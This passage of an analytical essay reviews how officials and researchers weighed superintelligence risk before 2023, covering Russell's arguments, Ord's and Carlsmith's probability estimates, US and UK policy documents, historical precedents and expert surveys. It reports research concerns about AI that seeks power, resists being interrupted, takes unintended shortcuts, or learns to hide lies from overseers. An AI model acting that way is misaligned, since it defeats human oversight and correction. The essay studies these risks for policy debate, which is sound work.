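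Dario Amodei and his co-authors were similarly careful in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). They noted that earlier discussion had highlighted extreme scenarios, such as superintelligent agents with badly specified objectives. They thought it was usually more productive to study practical problems with existing techniques, and described five that were ready for experiments. Their definition of an accident, which *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) quotes, covers cases where a designer had a certain objective in mind but the deployed system "produced harmful and unexpected results". That is close to the vacuum cleaner's mistake. The paper is good evidence that mainstream researchers took the first part of Russell's argument seriously, but it isn't evidence that they accepted his conclusion.

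Russell went further in *Human Compatible*, writing that he had "yet to see" a reasonable objection to the view that poorly designed superintelligent machines would be a serious risk to humanity. He also complained that Peter Stone's panel had called superhuman robots probably impossible without giving an argument. He compared the claim to an announcement by leading cancer biologists that they had always known there would never be a cure.

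Some dissenters proposed remedies other than research. A month after the White House report came out, Bill Hibbard, an AI researcher who had signed the letter, criticized it in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (2016). He expected machines to eventually do every job better and more cheaply than people, and he proposed a public right to know the purpose and workings of every advanced AI system.

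### Two published estimates

In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated about a 1 in 10 chance that unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human values, would cause an existential catastrophe within a century. He defined an existential catastrophe as one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, whether by extinction or in some other way. In an extract in Nautilus, he started from a 2016 survey in which AI researchers on average gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform human workers at every task by 2061. From such views he took a rough 1 in 2 chance that AI would outperform people at almost everything within the century. Together, his two estimates imply about a 1 in 5 chance of catastrophe if such AI arrives, which reflects his judgment of how hard it seemed to align such systems.

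In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, explained his reasoning in more detail. He divided the argument into six claims about the period up to 2070 and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true. He was considering AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy, and that make plans and understand what gaining power over people would let them do.

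| Claim, assuming those above it | Carlsmith's probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% |
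| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The whole calculation is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5 percent. Carlsmith gave reasons for most of the figures. He put the second claim at 80 percent because collections of specialized programs might do the work without any planning system. Even after a trillion dollars of damage, which he compared to about six Hurricane Katrinas, he thought catastrophe was far from certain because governments and companies might react strongly. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent, without giving new figures for the six claims.

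These estimates came too late for the 2016 White House report. The US National Security Commission could have used Ord's in its March 2021 report, but Carlsmith's appeared a month later. Before 2020, an official looking for numbers would have had to rely mainly on surveys of researchers.

### Whether it was possible and whether it was imminent

Etzioni polled AI researchers on when superintelligence would arrive, and most thought it would take more than 25 years. He called that "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts considered AI a threat to humanity. Russell, who had answered "more than 25 years", wrote a reply with Dafoe in MIT Technology Review. They pointed out that governments following the same reasoning would also ignore climate change. Bostrom, Etzioni's main target, had written in *Superintelligence* that no part of his argument required a breakthrough to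 be near.

In his reply, Etzioni apologized for a personal remark about Bostrom but conceded little else. He said he still disagreed about many of the details and that time would tell. He also thought the White House report had eased his concern about exaggerated press coverage.

Other skeptics also argued from AI's limits at the time. In *The Myth Of AI*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier imagined a swarm of small assassination drones and argued that governments should worry about the drones, whoever or whatever controlled them. He wrote that nobody had to worry about an AI controlling them, because no algorithm was good enough "for the time being". This was reasonable advice about drones in 2014, but it didn't cover what governments should do about later algorithms.

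MIRI replied to Brooks that a long wait for AGI is not reassuring if the safety work takes longer. In general, if a danger will arrive in *T* years and a solution takes *S* years to develop, work must begin within *T* − *S* years. With 50 years until AGI and ten years of work to do, a government could wait 40 years before starting. Skeptics had opinions about *T*, but nobody had a good estimate of *S*. In *Human Compatible*, Russell gave the example of an asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069. We would not wait until 2068 to start work on it, because we could not know in advance how long the work would take.

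The asteroid analogy makes preparation look easier than it was. Astronomers would know an asteroid's size and path, but researchers in 2016 did not know what an AGI would look like and might have spent years making the wrong kind of machine safe. Waiting was also defensible. The Oxford researcher Ben Garfinkel argued in 2020 that if progress was gradual, people should notice misbehavior in weaker systems well before it became catastrophic. Despite his concern, McAllester expected the first general AI to be safe and to be useful for testing ways to control its successors.

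Carlsmith also expected early warnings but did not want to depend on them. Developers might correct a system's behavior without correcting its objective. If they penalized it for lying, it might learn only to avoid lies they could detect. More capable systems would be better at predicting what people would catch, so warnings could become rarer as the danger grew. The Council's plan to watch for milestones would help only if somebody was already working on how to respond to them.

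### Rutherford and Szilard

Russell's favorite example is Rutherford's dismissal of atomic energy as "moonshine" on September 11, 1933. It is persuasive in large part because Szilard thought of the chain reaction so soon afterward. But Szilard had only an idea at that point. He did the uranium experiment that convinced him it would work in March 1939, five and a half years later.

There is also a selection problem, because people remember Rutherford's dismissal for being wrong and mostly forget the scientists who correctly dismissed some hopeless invention. Russell and his co-authors added a second famous mistake, by the British Astronomer Royal, Richard Woolley, who called interplanetary travel "utter bilge" in 1956, but another such example does not solve the problem. Estimating how often eminent scientists are wrong when they call something impossible would require collecting their correct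 dismissals as well.

Skeptics could cite nuclear history too. Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer, opened his talk *Superintelligence* (2016) by asking whether the first atomic bomb test might set fire to the atmosphere. That fear turned out to be false, but physicists took it seriously enough to calculate whether the reaction could sustain itself, and they found that it could not. AI researchers in 2016 had no comparable calculation that would have let officials dismiss fears of superintelligence.

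Rutherford's mistake shows that a leading expert can be confidently wrong about his own subject, so leading researchers' claims that superintelligence is impossible don't prove that it is. But the mistake is a single case that Russell chose for its outcome, so it gives almost no information about how likely superintelligence is.

### Guesswork and a small circle

Carlsmith agreed that his numbers were guesses. When he tried high and low values for the six claims, he got results from about 1 percent to 40 percent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* raises similar doubts about *The Precipice*. It questions whether Ord's figures imply more precision than the evidence allows and notes that he never defined "unaligned AI" exactly.

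The way someone divides the argument can also affect the answer. A person who knew nothing about Carlsmith's six claims and gave each a 50 percent chance would get 1.6 percent. With three claims, the same person would get 12.5 percent. Carlsmith tried a version with three claims and again got about 5 percent, but he admitted that this was a weak check because he was used to his earlier numbers. He also warned that a catastrophe could happen even if some of the six claims were false, which would make his figure too low.

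Officials who ignored these estimates were still guessing. As Carlsmith noted, people often bet on the future through their actions, even when they make no forecast. A government that does nothing is betting that the risk is small or can be dealt with later, and the skeptical panels had published no probability to support that bet. Ord thought the exact number mattered less than it seemed, since even a 1 in 100 chance of existential catastrophe would make AI a global priority. The estimates are too rough to distinguish 1 percent from 10, but they are a reason not to treat the risk as zero. They would be much less useful if the true figure were one in a million, because it is doubtful that the size of the loss should decide policy at such low odds.

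The people who produced the estimates also knew one another. Carlsmith wrote that the people he talked to most about AI risk were "heavily selected for being concerned" about it, and that he had tried to allow for this. He took his definition of existential catastrophe from Ord and thanked Daniel Dewey, Russell's co-author, for comments. Dewey and Ord had both worked at the Future of Humanity Institute. The 2015 letter came out of a private conference organized by the Future of Life Institute and CSER. Jaan Tallinn, who had co-founded both organizations, funded the conference, according to CRASSH, a Cambridge research center. Russell advised both organizations. An official should not have counted Ord's and Carlsmith's numbers as independent findings, and the two overlapping panels of skeptics were not independent either.

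This overlap is a good reason to give the numbers less weight, but a weaker one to dismiss Russell's argument, which Wiener had partly anticipated more than half a century before these organizations existed. Without trusting anyone in the group, an official could understand why the vacuum cleaner keeps emptying its container, and could ask skeptical researchers why a much more capable machine would not make the same kind of mistake.

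## The case for modest preparation

In 2016 the White House's National Science and Technology Council argued that the dispute between Russell and the skeptics made little difference to policy in the near to medium term, because the right policies were "almost exactly the same" whether or not fears of superintelligence were justified. People who take a middle position accept much of that claim. They think officials were right not to make superintelligence the main driver of AI policy, but that the possibility deserved some cheap preparation. They judge officials by whether they carried out that preparation.

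Both sides expressed something close to this view at the time. Stephen Smith, answering the White House's call for comments on behalf of AAAI, wrote that most AI researchers were skeptical about superintelligence, but he also called for urgent research on making AI safer and funding for a new discipline of AI safety engineering. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reprints his comment with several others. MIRI was far more worried than AAAI, yet it called the White House report "very promising" for acknowledging the risk and recommending research on longer-term capabilities. President Obama told *Wired* that general AI was still a reasonably long way off and that he wanted his national security team to worry more about nearer dangers, but he saw "some prudence in thinking about benchmarks" that would show general AI was approaching.

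### When the policies are the same

The Council argued that the best way to prepare for speculative long-term risks was to work on the milder risks already visible in security, privacy and safety, while funding some research on longer-term capabilities. An agency that learns to test today's software, for example, will be better at testing tomorrow's. Whether the same policies are right for both kinds of risk depends on what each measure costs and achieves.

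Suppose a measure, such as hiring staff who can test AI systems, costs *c* and prevents present harms worth *b*. If fears about superintelligence are justified, it also reduces that danger by an amount worth *d*.

| | Fears justified | Fears not justified |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Gain *b* + *d*, pay *c* | Gain *b*, pay *c* |
| Do not prepare | Save *c*, face the danger unprepared | Save *c* |

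If *b* is greater than *c*, hiring the staff is the better choice in both columns, and an official can do it without any opinion about superintelligence. If *c* is greater than *b* + *d*, the measure wastes money in both columns. The Council's claim holds in both cases, but it fails when *c* lies between *b* and *b* + *d*, because then the measure is worth its cost only if the fears are justified. Suppose a testing team costs $10 million a year. If it prevents $15 million worth of present harm, the government should hire it regardless. If it prevents only $4 million worth, the government should hire it only if the protection against superintelligence is worth the other $6 million, which depends on how likely the danger is.

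The Council did not check which case applied to each of its policies. It also compared kinds of policy, not amounts. An official who rejected the fears might still fund safety research, but one who accepted them would fund more of it and choose different problems.

The claim is least convincing for AI research in general, for which the Council wanted steadily increasing government funding. Its reasons were mainly economic. Jason Furman, who chaired the president's Council of Economic Advisers, said his biggest worry about AI was that there was not enough of it. This was ordinary growth policy unless fears of superintelligence were justified, in which case faster progress might leave less time to work out how to control such a system.

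Even people who accepted the fears disagreed about whether research should go faster or slower. In August 2017 the Foresight Institute, a California non-profit, held a workshop for 22 people from safety organizations, AI laboratories and elsewhere. Duettmann (2017), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, reported that some of the safety approaches they discussed would speed up AGI and others would delay it. One argument for speed was that a later AGI would run on more powerful hardware and might improve itself too quickly for anyone to correct it. Officials who took superintelligence seriously would therefore not have known whether to spend more or less on AI in general, but they would have had a clear reason to spend more on safety.

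The same-policies argument also implies that doubts about superintelligence don't excuse governments from taking measures that are worthwhile even if superintelligence is a fantasy.

### What present harms would have paid for

Governments could have prepared cheaply in at least five ways: supporting safety research, hiring technical staff, holding international talks, making contingency plans, and learning something about what the largest AI projects were doing. Duettmann reported that the workshop's participants gave estimates for AGI ranging from 0 to 80 years, and concluded that safety work should be useful across that whole range. This is clearest for measures that also reduce present harms.

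Safety research had the widest support. Ian Goodfellow, then at OpenAI, told the White House that public funding could help researchers learn to build systems that understand what their users want before serious problems arose. Alex Kozak of X, Google's laboratory for experimental projects, endorsed the research topics in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" because they would lead to better and safer products. Bostrom, whose comment MIRI also reprinted, proposed four topics he considered ready to start. One was how to stop a learning system from finding unintended shortcuts to its goal, which matters as much for a cleaning robot as for a superintelligence. Another was how to ensure that people can interrupt a system that would earn more reward if they didn't. This problem was less pressing for the products of 2016, and a government concerned only with present harms would probably have funded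 it less.

Modest preparation could have cost little. According to the National Science and Technology Council, the U.S. federal government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015 and expected to spend about $1.2 billion in 2016. One percent of the 2016 figure would have been $12 million.

Present harms made it even easier to justify hiring technical staff. One company's photo-captioning program had labeled pictures of dark-skinned people as gorillas, even though it had performed well on most photos in testing. Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon, told a White House workshop that the best protection was to list possible bad outcomes and build a specialized test for each. The Council recommended that agencies recruit senior technical experts when they regulate products that use AI, and that they borrow staff from universities and other organizations.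 The same people could have tested later systems for more dangerous abilities. But Moore's method can only catch failures that somebody has thought of. Andrew Critch of MIRI argued in his comment that AI researchers needed the habit, common in computer security, of searching creatively for ways a system might fail. Hiring people with that habit would also have helped protect against ordinary hackers.

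The government was already holding international talks, and the case for them rested on weapons, trade and privacy. The Council reported discussions with Japan, South Korea, Germany, Poland, Britain and Italy, and in several international bodies, and it recommended a government-wide strategy for expanding them. The Trump White House later pointed to the US delegations it had led to G7 technology meetings in 2017 and 2018. Concern about superintelligence would have changed the agenda and who took part. The participants in the Foresight workshop feared a race in which developers neglected safety to finish first. Duettmann described coordination between the United States and Asian countries as a primary concern, especially coordination with China, which was not among the countries the Council named.

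The case for contingency plans depends more on the long-term worry. Present harms justified planning for a failure of automated trading or driverless cars, and Smith wanted the government to consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings so that people could keep control. But present harms did not justify planning for what to do if a laboratory announced that it had built something close to AGI. A small group of officials could still have worked out whom to call, what legal powers the government had and what evidence they would want to see. This would have taken some staff time and a few exercises.

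Present harms provided the least support for government knowledge of large training runs, the computations that produce AI models from data. A small program can recommend unfair prison sentences, so the size of a training run is a poor guide to how much harm a system is doing now. Size is a more useful guide to which organizations might be approaching general AI. Large runs also need a lot of hardware, and Duettmann noted that governments could monitor hardware more easily than software. A short confidential report from a few companies would have cost the government little, though the companies would have worried about their secrets.

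Few officials in 2016 could have known that the size of training runs would matter so much, though this was much easier to see after GPT-3. The Council did see the more general problem that progress would become harder to follow if competition made commercial laboratories more secretive, and it noted that most basic AI research was still public. It admired the way airlines share data about accidents and near misses, and wanted something similar for automated vehicles. For AI as a whole, it recommended only that industry keep the government informed.

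### Monitoring in Washington

Recommendations 10 to 12 of the 2016 report called for watching for milestones, following AI abroad and hearing from industry. Recommendation 10 also called for the Council's AI subcommittee to update its list of milestones as expert opinion changed. None of the three recommendations came with a budget or a deadline.

At the workshops and in other meetings, officials had asked researchers which milestones might show that general AI was approaching, and the researchers gave three kinds of answers. Some expected systems to handle gradually broader and less structured tasks, and the Council suggested the example of a robot that could do all routine housecleaning as well as a person. Others expected separate AI methods to merge, so that engineers could use one method where they had previously needed several. A third group looked for solutions to particular technical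 problems, especially transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned from one task to another. For example, a program that had learned to translate English into Spanish could then learn more quickly to write poetry in Russian.

This was a sensible start, but the milestones were poor warning signs. They came from three different theories of how AGI would arrive, so researchers could agree that AI had reached one of them and still disagree about whether AGI was any closer. The Council also did not say what officials should do if AI reached a milestone, and neither did Obama in his remarks. He thought that if people could see general intelligence coming over three or five decades, future generations would be able to "figure it out".

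It is unclear how much monitoring followed. Michael Garris described the subcommittee he co-chaired in his 2017 slides, *National Strategy on Artificial Intelligence*. Its charter ran from May 6, 2016 to July 31, 2017, and one of its seven functions was to report to federal officials on AI in government and the private sector. Garris listed milestones among the topics of the 2016 report. For the subcommittee's own coordination work, he mentioned implementing the federal research plan and topics such as reliability, safety and privacy, but not progress toward AGI.

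The subcommittee continued after its original charter expired. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Update from the National Science and Technology Council Select Committee* (2018) records that a more senior committee gave it guidance on its tasks in November 2018. The senior officials also discussed how to track the government's implementation of its research plan. The update does not mention milestones or general AI. There is no known public monitoring report of the kind Recommendation 10 described, but that is weak evidence that nobody wrote one, because the recommendation asked for reports to senior officials and let the subcommittee decide whether to tell the public.

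Congress later gave the task a firmer legal basis. A law dated January 1, 2021 provided for an advisory committee on AI, in a section of the U.S. Code titled *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee* (NAIAC). According to the text published by FindLaw, the committee must advise the president on several subjects, one of which is the state of the science, "including progress toward artificial general intelligence". But its 26 experts first met in May 2022, sixteen months after the law, according to NAIAC (2023), and its report on that first year did not come out until 2023. The president therefore had no advice on AGI from the committee for most of the period before ChatGPT.

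### The research plans

A day after the White House report, the government's National Science and Technology Council published the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), which made the safety and security of AI systems one of its seven strategies. Most of that chapter concerned problems with existing technology, such as making systems explainable, checking that they work as intended and protecting them from attack. But the plan also briefly discussed long-term safety. It said AI systems might eventually improve themselves by rewriting their own software, and called for research on ways to monitor such systems, confine them during testing and teach them what their users value.

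This went well beyond the National Science and Technology Council's other report, which treated self-improvement as a prediction that some people made. The plan called for research on some of the same problems that worried Russell and Bostrom. When the Trump administration updated the plan in June 2019, it kept the strategy on safety and security and the passage on long-term safety.

The plans set priorities and left budgets to the agencies, so they do not show how much money went to the long-term work. Some of the nearer-term research went ahead, such as the program on explainable AI that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began in 2017. There is no comparable public record of a federal program before 2023 devoted to controlling self-improving systems. An official could truthfully say that the government had recognized the problem, but not that it had paid for much work on it.

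### London in 2021

The UK's *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (February 2021) listed "AI monitoring" as a planned function of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, the government's advisory body on AI. Ministers were still considering what the body should do and did not explain what it would monitor.

Seven months later, the UK Government's *National AI Strategy* (2021) was much clearer. It said the government took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" and the unforeseeable changes it would bring. It did not claim that AGI was near or cite any estimate of when it might arrive. The strategy was an economic plan with the declared aim of making Britain an AI superpower, and the passage on long-term risk takes up less than a page near the end. This is very close to the balance the middle position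 recommends.

The UK Government attached several tasks to the statement. The Office for AI, a small unit shared by two ministries, would coordinate work across departments to assess long-term safety and risks, including a review of the government's own technical expertise. The government also promised to monitor AI progress more precisely and promptly. Within six months, it would set up teams to look for medium-term and long-term AI safety problems. Over a year or more, it would work with defense and security officials and leading researchers to learn how to anticipate and prevent catastrophes.

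These commitments were better than Washington's because an office was responsible for them and some had deadlines. They were still mostly promises to assess and understand. The government did not say how much it would spend on them or what it would do if the assessments were alarming. It is unclear whether the horizon-scanning teams existed by the spring of 2022, when they were due. A white paper on regulating AI, promised in the same list for early 2022, did not appear until March 2023.

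The strategy nevertheless weakens one defense of earlier officials, that they could not prepare for AGI while it seemed distant. Many researchers still thought AGI was decades away in 2021, but British ministers mentioned the risk, assigned it to an office and carried on with an ambitious program of economic growth. Officials could have done most of this in 2016, though GPT-3 had made the subject easier to raise by 2021.

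### The American law of 2022

The United States took a broader step in December 2022. Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, had proposed in June that the government assess dangers that could set back civilization as a whole. Congress added a version of their proposal, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, to the annual defense bill, and President Biden signed it on December 23. The act required the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of such risks over the next 30 years, including expert estimates of their likelihood. The first report to Congress was due within a year. The agencies also had to plan how to meet survivors' basic needs and test the plan in an exercise.

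The act lists pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change, and accidental and deliberate threats from emerging technologies. The last category is broad enough to cover AGI, which the act does not name. The research organization RAND published the resulting assessment in October 2024 and treated AI as one of six hazards.

This was the kind of preparation the middle position recommends, since it didn't require people to agree first that any particular catastrophe was likely. But it came too late to affect what officials did about AI before 2023, and part of it would have been little use against Russell's danger. Stores of food and backup power could help people survive if an AI failure shut down the electricity grid, but not regain control of a system able to out-plan them.

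### Asteroids

Governments have prepared for other disasters that most experts thought unlikely, and the search for asteroids is the clearest success. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance that an asteroid between one and ten kilometers across would hit Earth in an average century at about 1 in 6,000. Astronomers broadly agree on how often such impacts happen because they can count craters and asteroids.

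In 1998 NASA set out to find 90 percent of the near-Earth asteroids larger than a kilometer within ten years, and it did so a couple of years late. In 2005 Congress told it to find 90 percent of those larger than 140 meters by the end of 2020, a target it missed by a wide margin. The annual budget for the work grew from only about $4 million in 2009 to about $40 million by 2014. The search has been worth it partly for the reassurance. Astronomers have found most of the large asteroids and none is on course to hit Earth, so Ord could lower his estimate for the coming century to about 1 in 120,000. In September 2022 NASA also tested a defense, at a cost of roughly $325 million, by crashing a spacecraft into a small asteroid, which measurably changed its orbit.

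Ord estimated a 1 in 10 chance of a catastrophe from unaligned AI, about 600 times his estimate for a large asteroid impact in an average century. That ratio is very weak grounds for saying that governments should have spent far more on AI safety than on asteroids, because the asteroid figure comes from observation and the AI figure from one philosopher's judgment. AI researchers also had no equivalent of a telescope survey. Astronomers can show that the danger from asteroids is small by searching most of the sky and finding no dangerous ones, but the absence of dangerous AI systems in 2016 was little evidence about the systems of 2046.

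The comparison is more useful for judging small expenditures. Congress was willing to pay a few million dollars a year for information about a 1 in 6,000 danger. It assigned the task to an agency with a numerical target and a deadline, while AGI monitoring had no target or deadline.

### Pandemic influenza

An influenza pandemic is a much more likely disaster. The twentieth century had three, in 1918, 1957 and 1968, so planners could expect one every few decades. Virologists agreed that there would be another but disagreed about which strain would cause it and how severe it would be. In 2005 many were worried about H5N1, a bird flu that had killed about half of the people known to have caught it but rarely spread from one person to another.

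That November President George W. Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion to prepare, and Congress provided about $6.1 billion over the following months. The money went to antiviral drugs, vaccines and factories to make them, and better surveillance. The pandemic that arrived in 2009 came from a different strain, H1N1. The stockpiled H5N1 vaccine was useless against it, but the factories, drugs and surveillance still helped. A planner worried about AI could similarly conclude that staff who can test many kinds of systems are a safer investment than a defense against one imagined system.

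The 1976 swine flu vaccination program shows how preparation can go wrong. That year a new swine flu killed a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and some scientists feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. President Gerald Ford's administration vaccinated more than 40 million people at a cost of well over $100 million. The pandemic never came, and officials stopped the program in December after some of those vaccinated developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a paralyzing disorder. In a review for the government, *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg criticized officials for deciding to make the vaccine and give it to the whole country in a single step, when they could have made it first and waited for more evidence. Someone who doubted the danger of AI in 2016 could have used this as an argument against broad restrictions, but not against research or monitoring, which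 correspond to making the vaccine and waiting.

The comparison with AI fails because there was much less evidence to work from. Doctors had seen pandemics, could study the virus and knew roughly how a vaccine would work. AI researchers had no record of catastrophes to show how often they happen, and nobody knew what a reliable safeguard would look like. Influenza also has no commercial value, while every year of delay in AI harms companies and patients in ways they can identify.

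### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA, made by joining genetic material from different organisms, is the closest precedent because the danger was new and nobody could quantify it. In July 1974, eleven scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford asked biologists around the world to postpone certain experiments, such as putting genes from tumor viruses into bacteria. They acknowledged that their concern was based on judgments about potential risks, since there was very little experimental evidence, and that some worthwhile research would have to wait.

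Biologists were divided. The Nobel laureate James Watson signed the letter and later regretted it, while others thought Berg's group had asked for too little. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in February 1975 and agreed to let most of the work resume under safety rules that became stricter as the estimated risk rose. The National Institutes of Health turned this approach into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The voluntary pause had lasted about seven months, and the main burdens were delayed experiments and the need for special laboratories. Researchers then tested the danger directly. In one set of experiments, they put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and exposed mice to the bacteria, which were far less infectious than the virus itself. The NIH relaxed its rules within a few years.

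This history undermines the idea that officials must wait for a consensus or a probability estimate before they act. It also partly supports the skeptics, because the feared disaster did not happen and Berg's group had probably been too cautious. The precautions were still worthwhile because they were limited and reversible, and the scientists who asked for them went on to find out whether they were necessary.

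AI researchers in 2016 could not have copied the pause, because nobody could say which AI experiment would be dangerous, whereas Berg's group could name the experiments it wanted to stop. The NIH could also enforce its guidelines by withholding grants, but much of the most advanced AI research took place in companies that did not need federal money, and the Council expected progress to come mainly from the private sector. The government could have copied the research that followed the pause, by paying skeptics and worriers to design experiments that would show which of them was right. Some members of the AAAI panel had asked for such work in 2009.

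## What AI researchers told surveys before 2023

Officials could defer to AI researchers as a field only if those researchers broadly agreed. The White House report described a consensus that AGI was decades away, and JASON wrote that most computer scientists considered claims of an existential threat from AI uninformed at best. By the end of 2022, researchers had run several surveys that could test these descriptions of the field's views. Most asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), a term that pollsters coined because they thought phrases like "human-level intelligence" would put some researchers off. The surveys defined HLMI differently, which probably affected the answers.

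### Early polls

In 1972 Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. Most thought it would take at least 50 years, according to the 2019 expert survey *Forecasting Transformative AI*. Michie also asked about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. According to his summary, quoted in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), about half called the risk negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming.

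The most skeptical result came from a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, held 50 years after the meeting there that founded the field. The organizers asked participants to vote on when machines would first be able to simulate "learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of the 123 who voted, 41 percent chose more than 50 years and another 41 percent chose never. The participants included the surviving members of the 1956 meeting, other prominent researchers and a group of graduate students. Some voters may have doubted that a machine could simulate every aspect of human intelligence but still expected it to do most jobs. Even so, the vote was good evidence for the skeptics. The organizers did not publish the results, but Müller, a philosopher who had attended, and Bostrom obtained them and printed some.

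In two later polls, of 21 and 35 people, the estimated date by which human-level AI would have a 50% chance of arriving fell between 2030 and 2050. Both polls took place at conferences about machine intelligence, where attendees were unlikely to think human-level AI was impossible.

### Müller and Bostrom's survey

Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups between November 2012 and May 2013. They defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Each respondent gave the years by which such a machine would be 10, 50 and 90 percent likely to exist, or chose "never". Respondents then assumed that HLMI would eventually exist and divided 100 percentage points among five possible effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

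| Group | Asked | Replied | Median year by which HLMI is 50% likely | Mean probability of a bad or extremely bad effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 (49%) | 2048 | 35% |
| Participants in two conferences on AGI | 111 | 72 (65%) | 2040 | 36% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | about 250 | 26 (10%) | 2050 | 19% |
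| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 100 | 29 (29%) | 2050 | 21% |
| All | 549 | 170 (31%) | 2040 | 31% |

For an existential catastrophe alone, the average was 8 percent among the most-cited authors and 24 percent among the AGI conference participants.

Critics objected to the sample. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading experts in AI, while the largest group came from the AGI conferences. The objection is fair, because most people who attend a conference on AGI already believe in it. But an official who counted only the leading experts would still have found even odds of HLMI by 2050 and a one-in-five chance that its effect would be bad. The leading experts differed more from the AGI group on whether superintelligence would follow within 30 years of HLMI. They gave it a median 50 percent chance,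 while the AGI group gave it 90 percent.

Müller and Bostrom also left the "never" answers out of their averages. This hardly affects the 50 percent date, because only seven people answered "never" for it. But 28 people did so for the 90 percent date, so the published median of 2075 is too early.

Bostrom used the results in *Superintelligence* in 2014, and a short version of the paper came out the same year. The full chapter, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, appeared on June 18, 2016, almost four months before the White House report.

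### What the White House took from it

The National Science and Technology Council cited this survey in its passage on monitoring. The Council reported that 80 percent of respondents believed human-level General AI would eventually arrive, that half thought it at least 50 percent likely by 2040, and that most expected General AI to surpass humans in general intelligence. It called the predictions "highly uncertain", but thought such surveys were useful if researchers repeated them often enough to track changes of opinion. The 80 percent figure probably reflects the 16.5 percent of respondents who chose "never" when asked for the year by which such AI would be 90 percent likely. Only 4 percent chose "never" when asked the same question for a 50 percent likelihood, so the Council may have understated how many thought it would arrive.

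The dates fit badly with the rest of the White House report. In their covering letter, Holdren and Smith called human-level AI "very unlikely" within 20 years, or by 2036. The median respondent gave HLMI a 10 percent chance by 2022 and a 50 percent chance by 2040, and a straight line between those points gives about 40 percent by 2036. For the most-cited authors, who gave 10 percent by 2024 and 50 percent by 2050, the same rough calculation gives about 28 percent, which few people would call very unlikely.

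In its defense, the Council could have argued that AGI might come later than HLMI, because matching people across all cognitive tasks is harder than doing most jobs as well as a typical person. It could also have pointed out that the consensus it described was among private-sector experts, whom Müller and Bostrom did not survey separately. Finally, it could have cited the long record of failed predictions as a reason to distrust early dates. But an official who discounts the experts' forecasts because of that record is relying on his own judgment, and can't also claim to be following an expert consensus.

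In its White House report, the Council said that most surveyed researchers expected machines to surpass people, but nowhere, even in its passages on monitoring and superintelligence, did it include the same respondents' answers about harm. Those answers were easy to find, since the abstract of Müller and Bostrom's chapter gives their estimate of the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome, about one in three.

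Some of the answers on harm supported the Council's statement that many researchers had a positive view. On average, respondents gave the two good outcomes a combined probability of 52 percent, and the most-cited authors gave them 60 percent. The Council could have reported both results in a sentence. Leaving them out was a failure of inquiry, whatever officials should have concluded about the risk itself.

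### The quarrel over Etzioni's poll

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, published a rival poll on September 20, 2016, three weeks before the White House report. AAAI had sent it that March to 193 of its fellows, researchers it had elected for sustained contributions to the field. *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019), a summary by AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, reports that 80 of them replied, or 41 percent. Etzioni quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked only when people would achieve it. Nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5 percent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent chose more than 25 years and 25 percent chose never.

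Etzioni took these answers to mean that few experts saw a threat. Dafoe and Russell objected in MIT Technology Review that he had not asked anyone about a threat. Müller and Bostrom had asked about one in their survey, and Dafoe and Russell reported that more than half of the most-cited authors who replied to it gave at least a 15 percent chance to a bad or extremely bad effect.

Dafoe and Russell also argued that the two surveys agreed about timing. Someone with the typical views of the most-cited authors would expect HLMI around 2050 and give superintelligence a 50 percent chance of following within another 30 years. That person would expect superintelligence long after 2041, and so would have to choose "more than 25 years" or "never" in Etzioni's poll. So would someone who gave it a 20 percent chance of arriving within 25 years, because Etzioni did not ask for probabilities. *Expert and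 Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* similarly found that the two sets of answers look alike if Etzioni's question is compared with Müller and Bostrom's question about a 90 percent chance of HLMI.

Dafoe and Russell overstated one point when they suggested that Etzioni's headline could just as easily have been that 75 percent of experts thought superintelligent AI was inevitable. The fellows who chose a date may have thought superintelligence likely but not inevitable.

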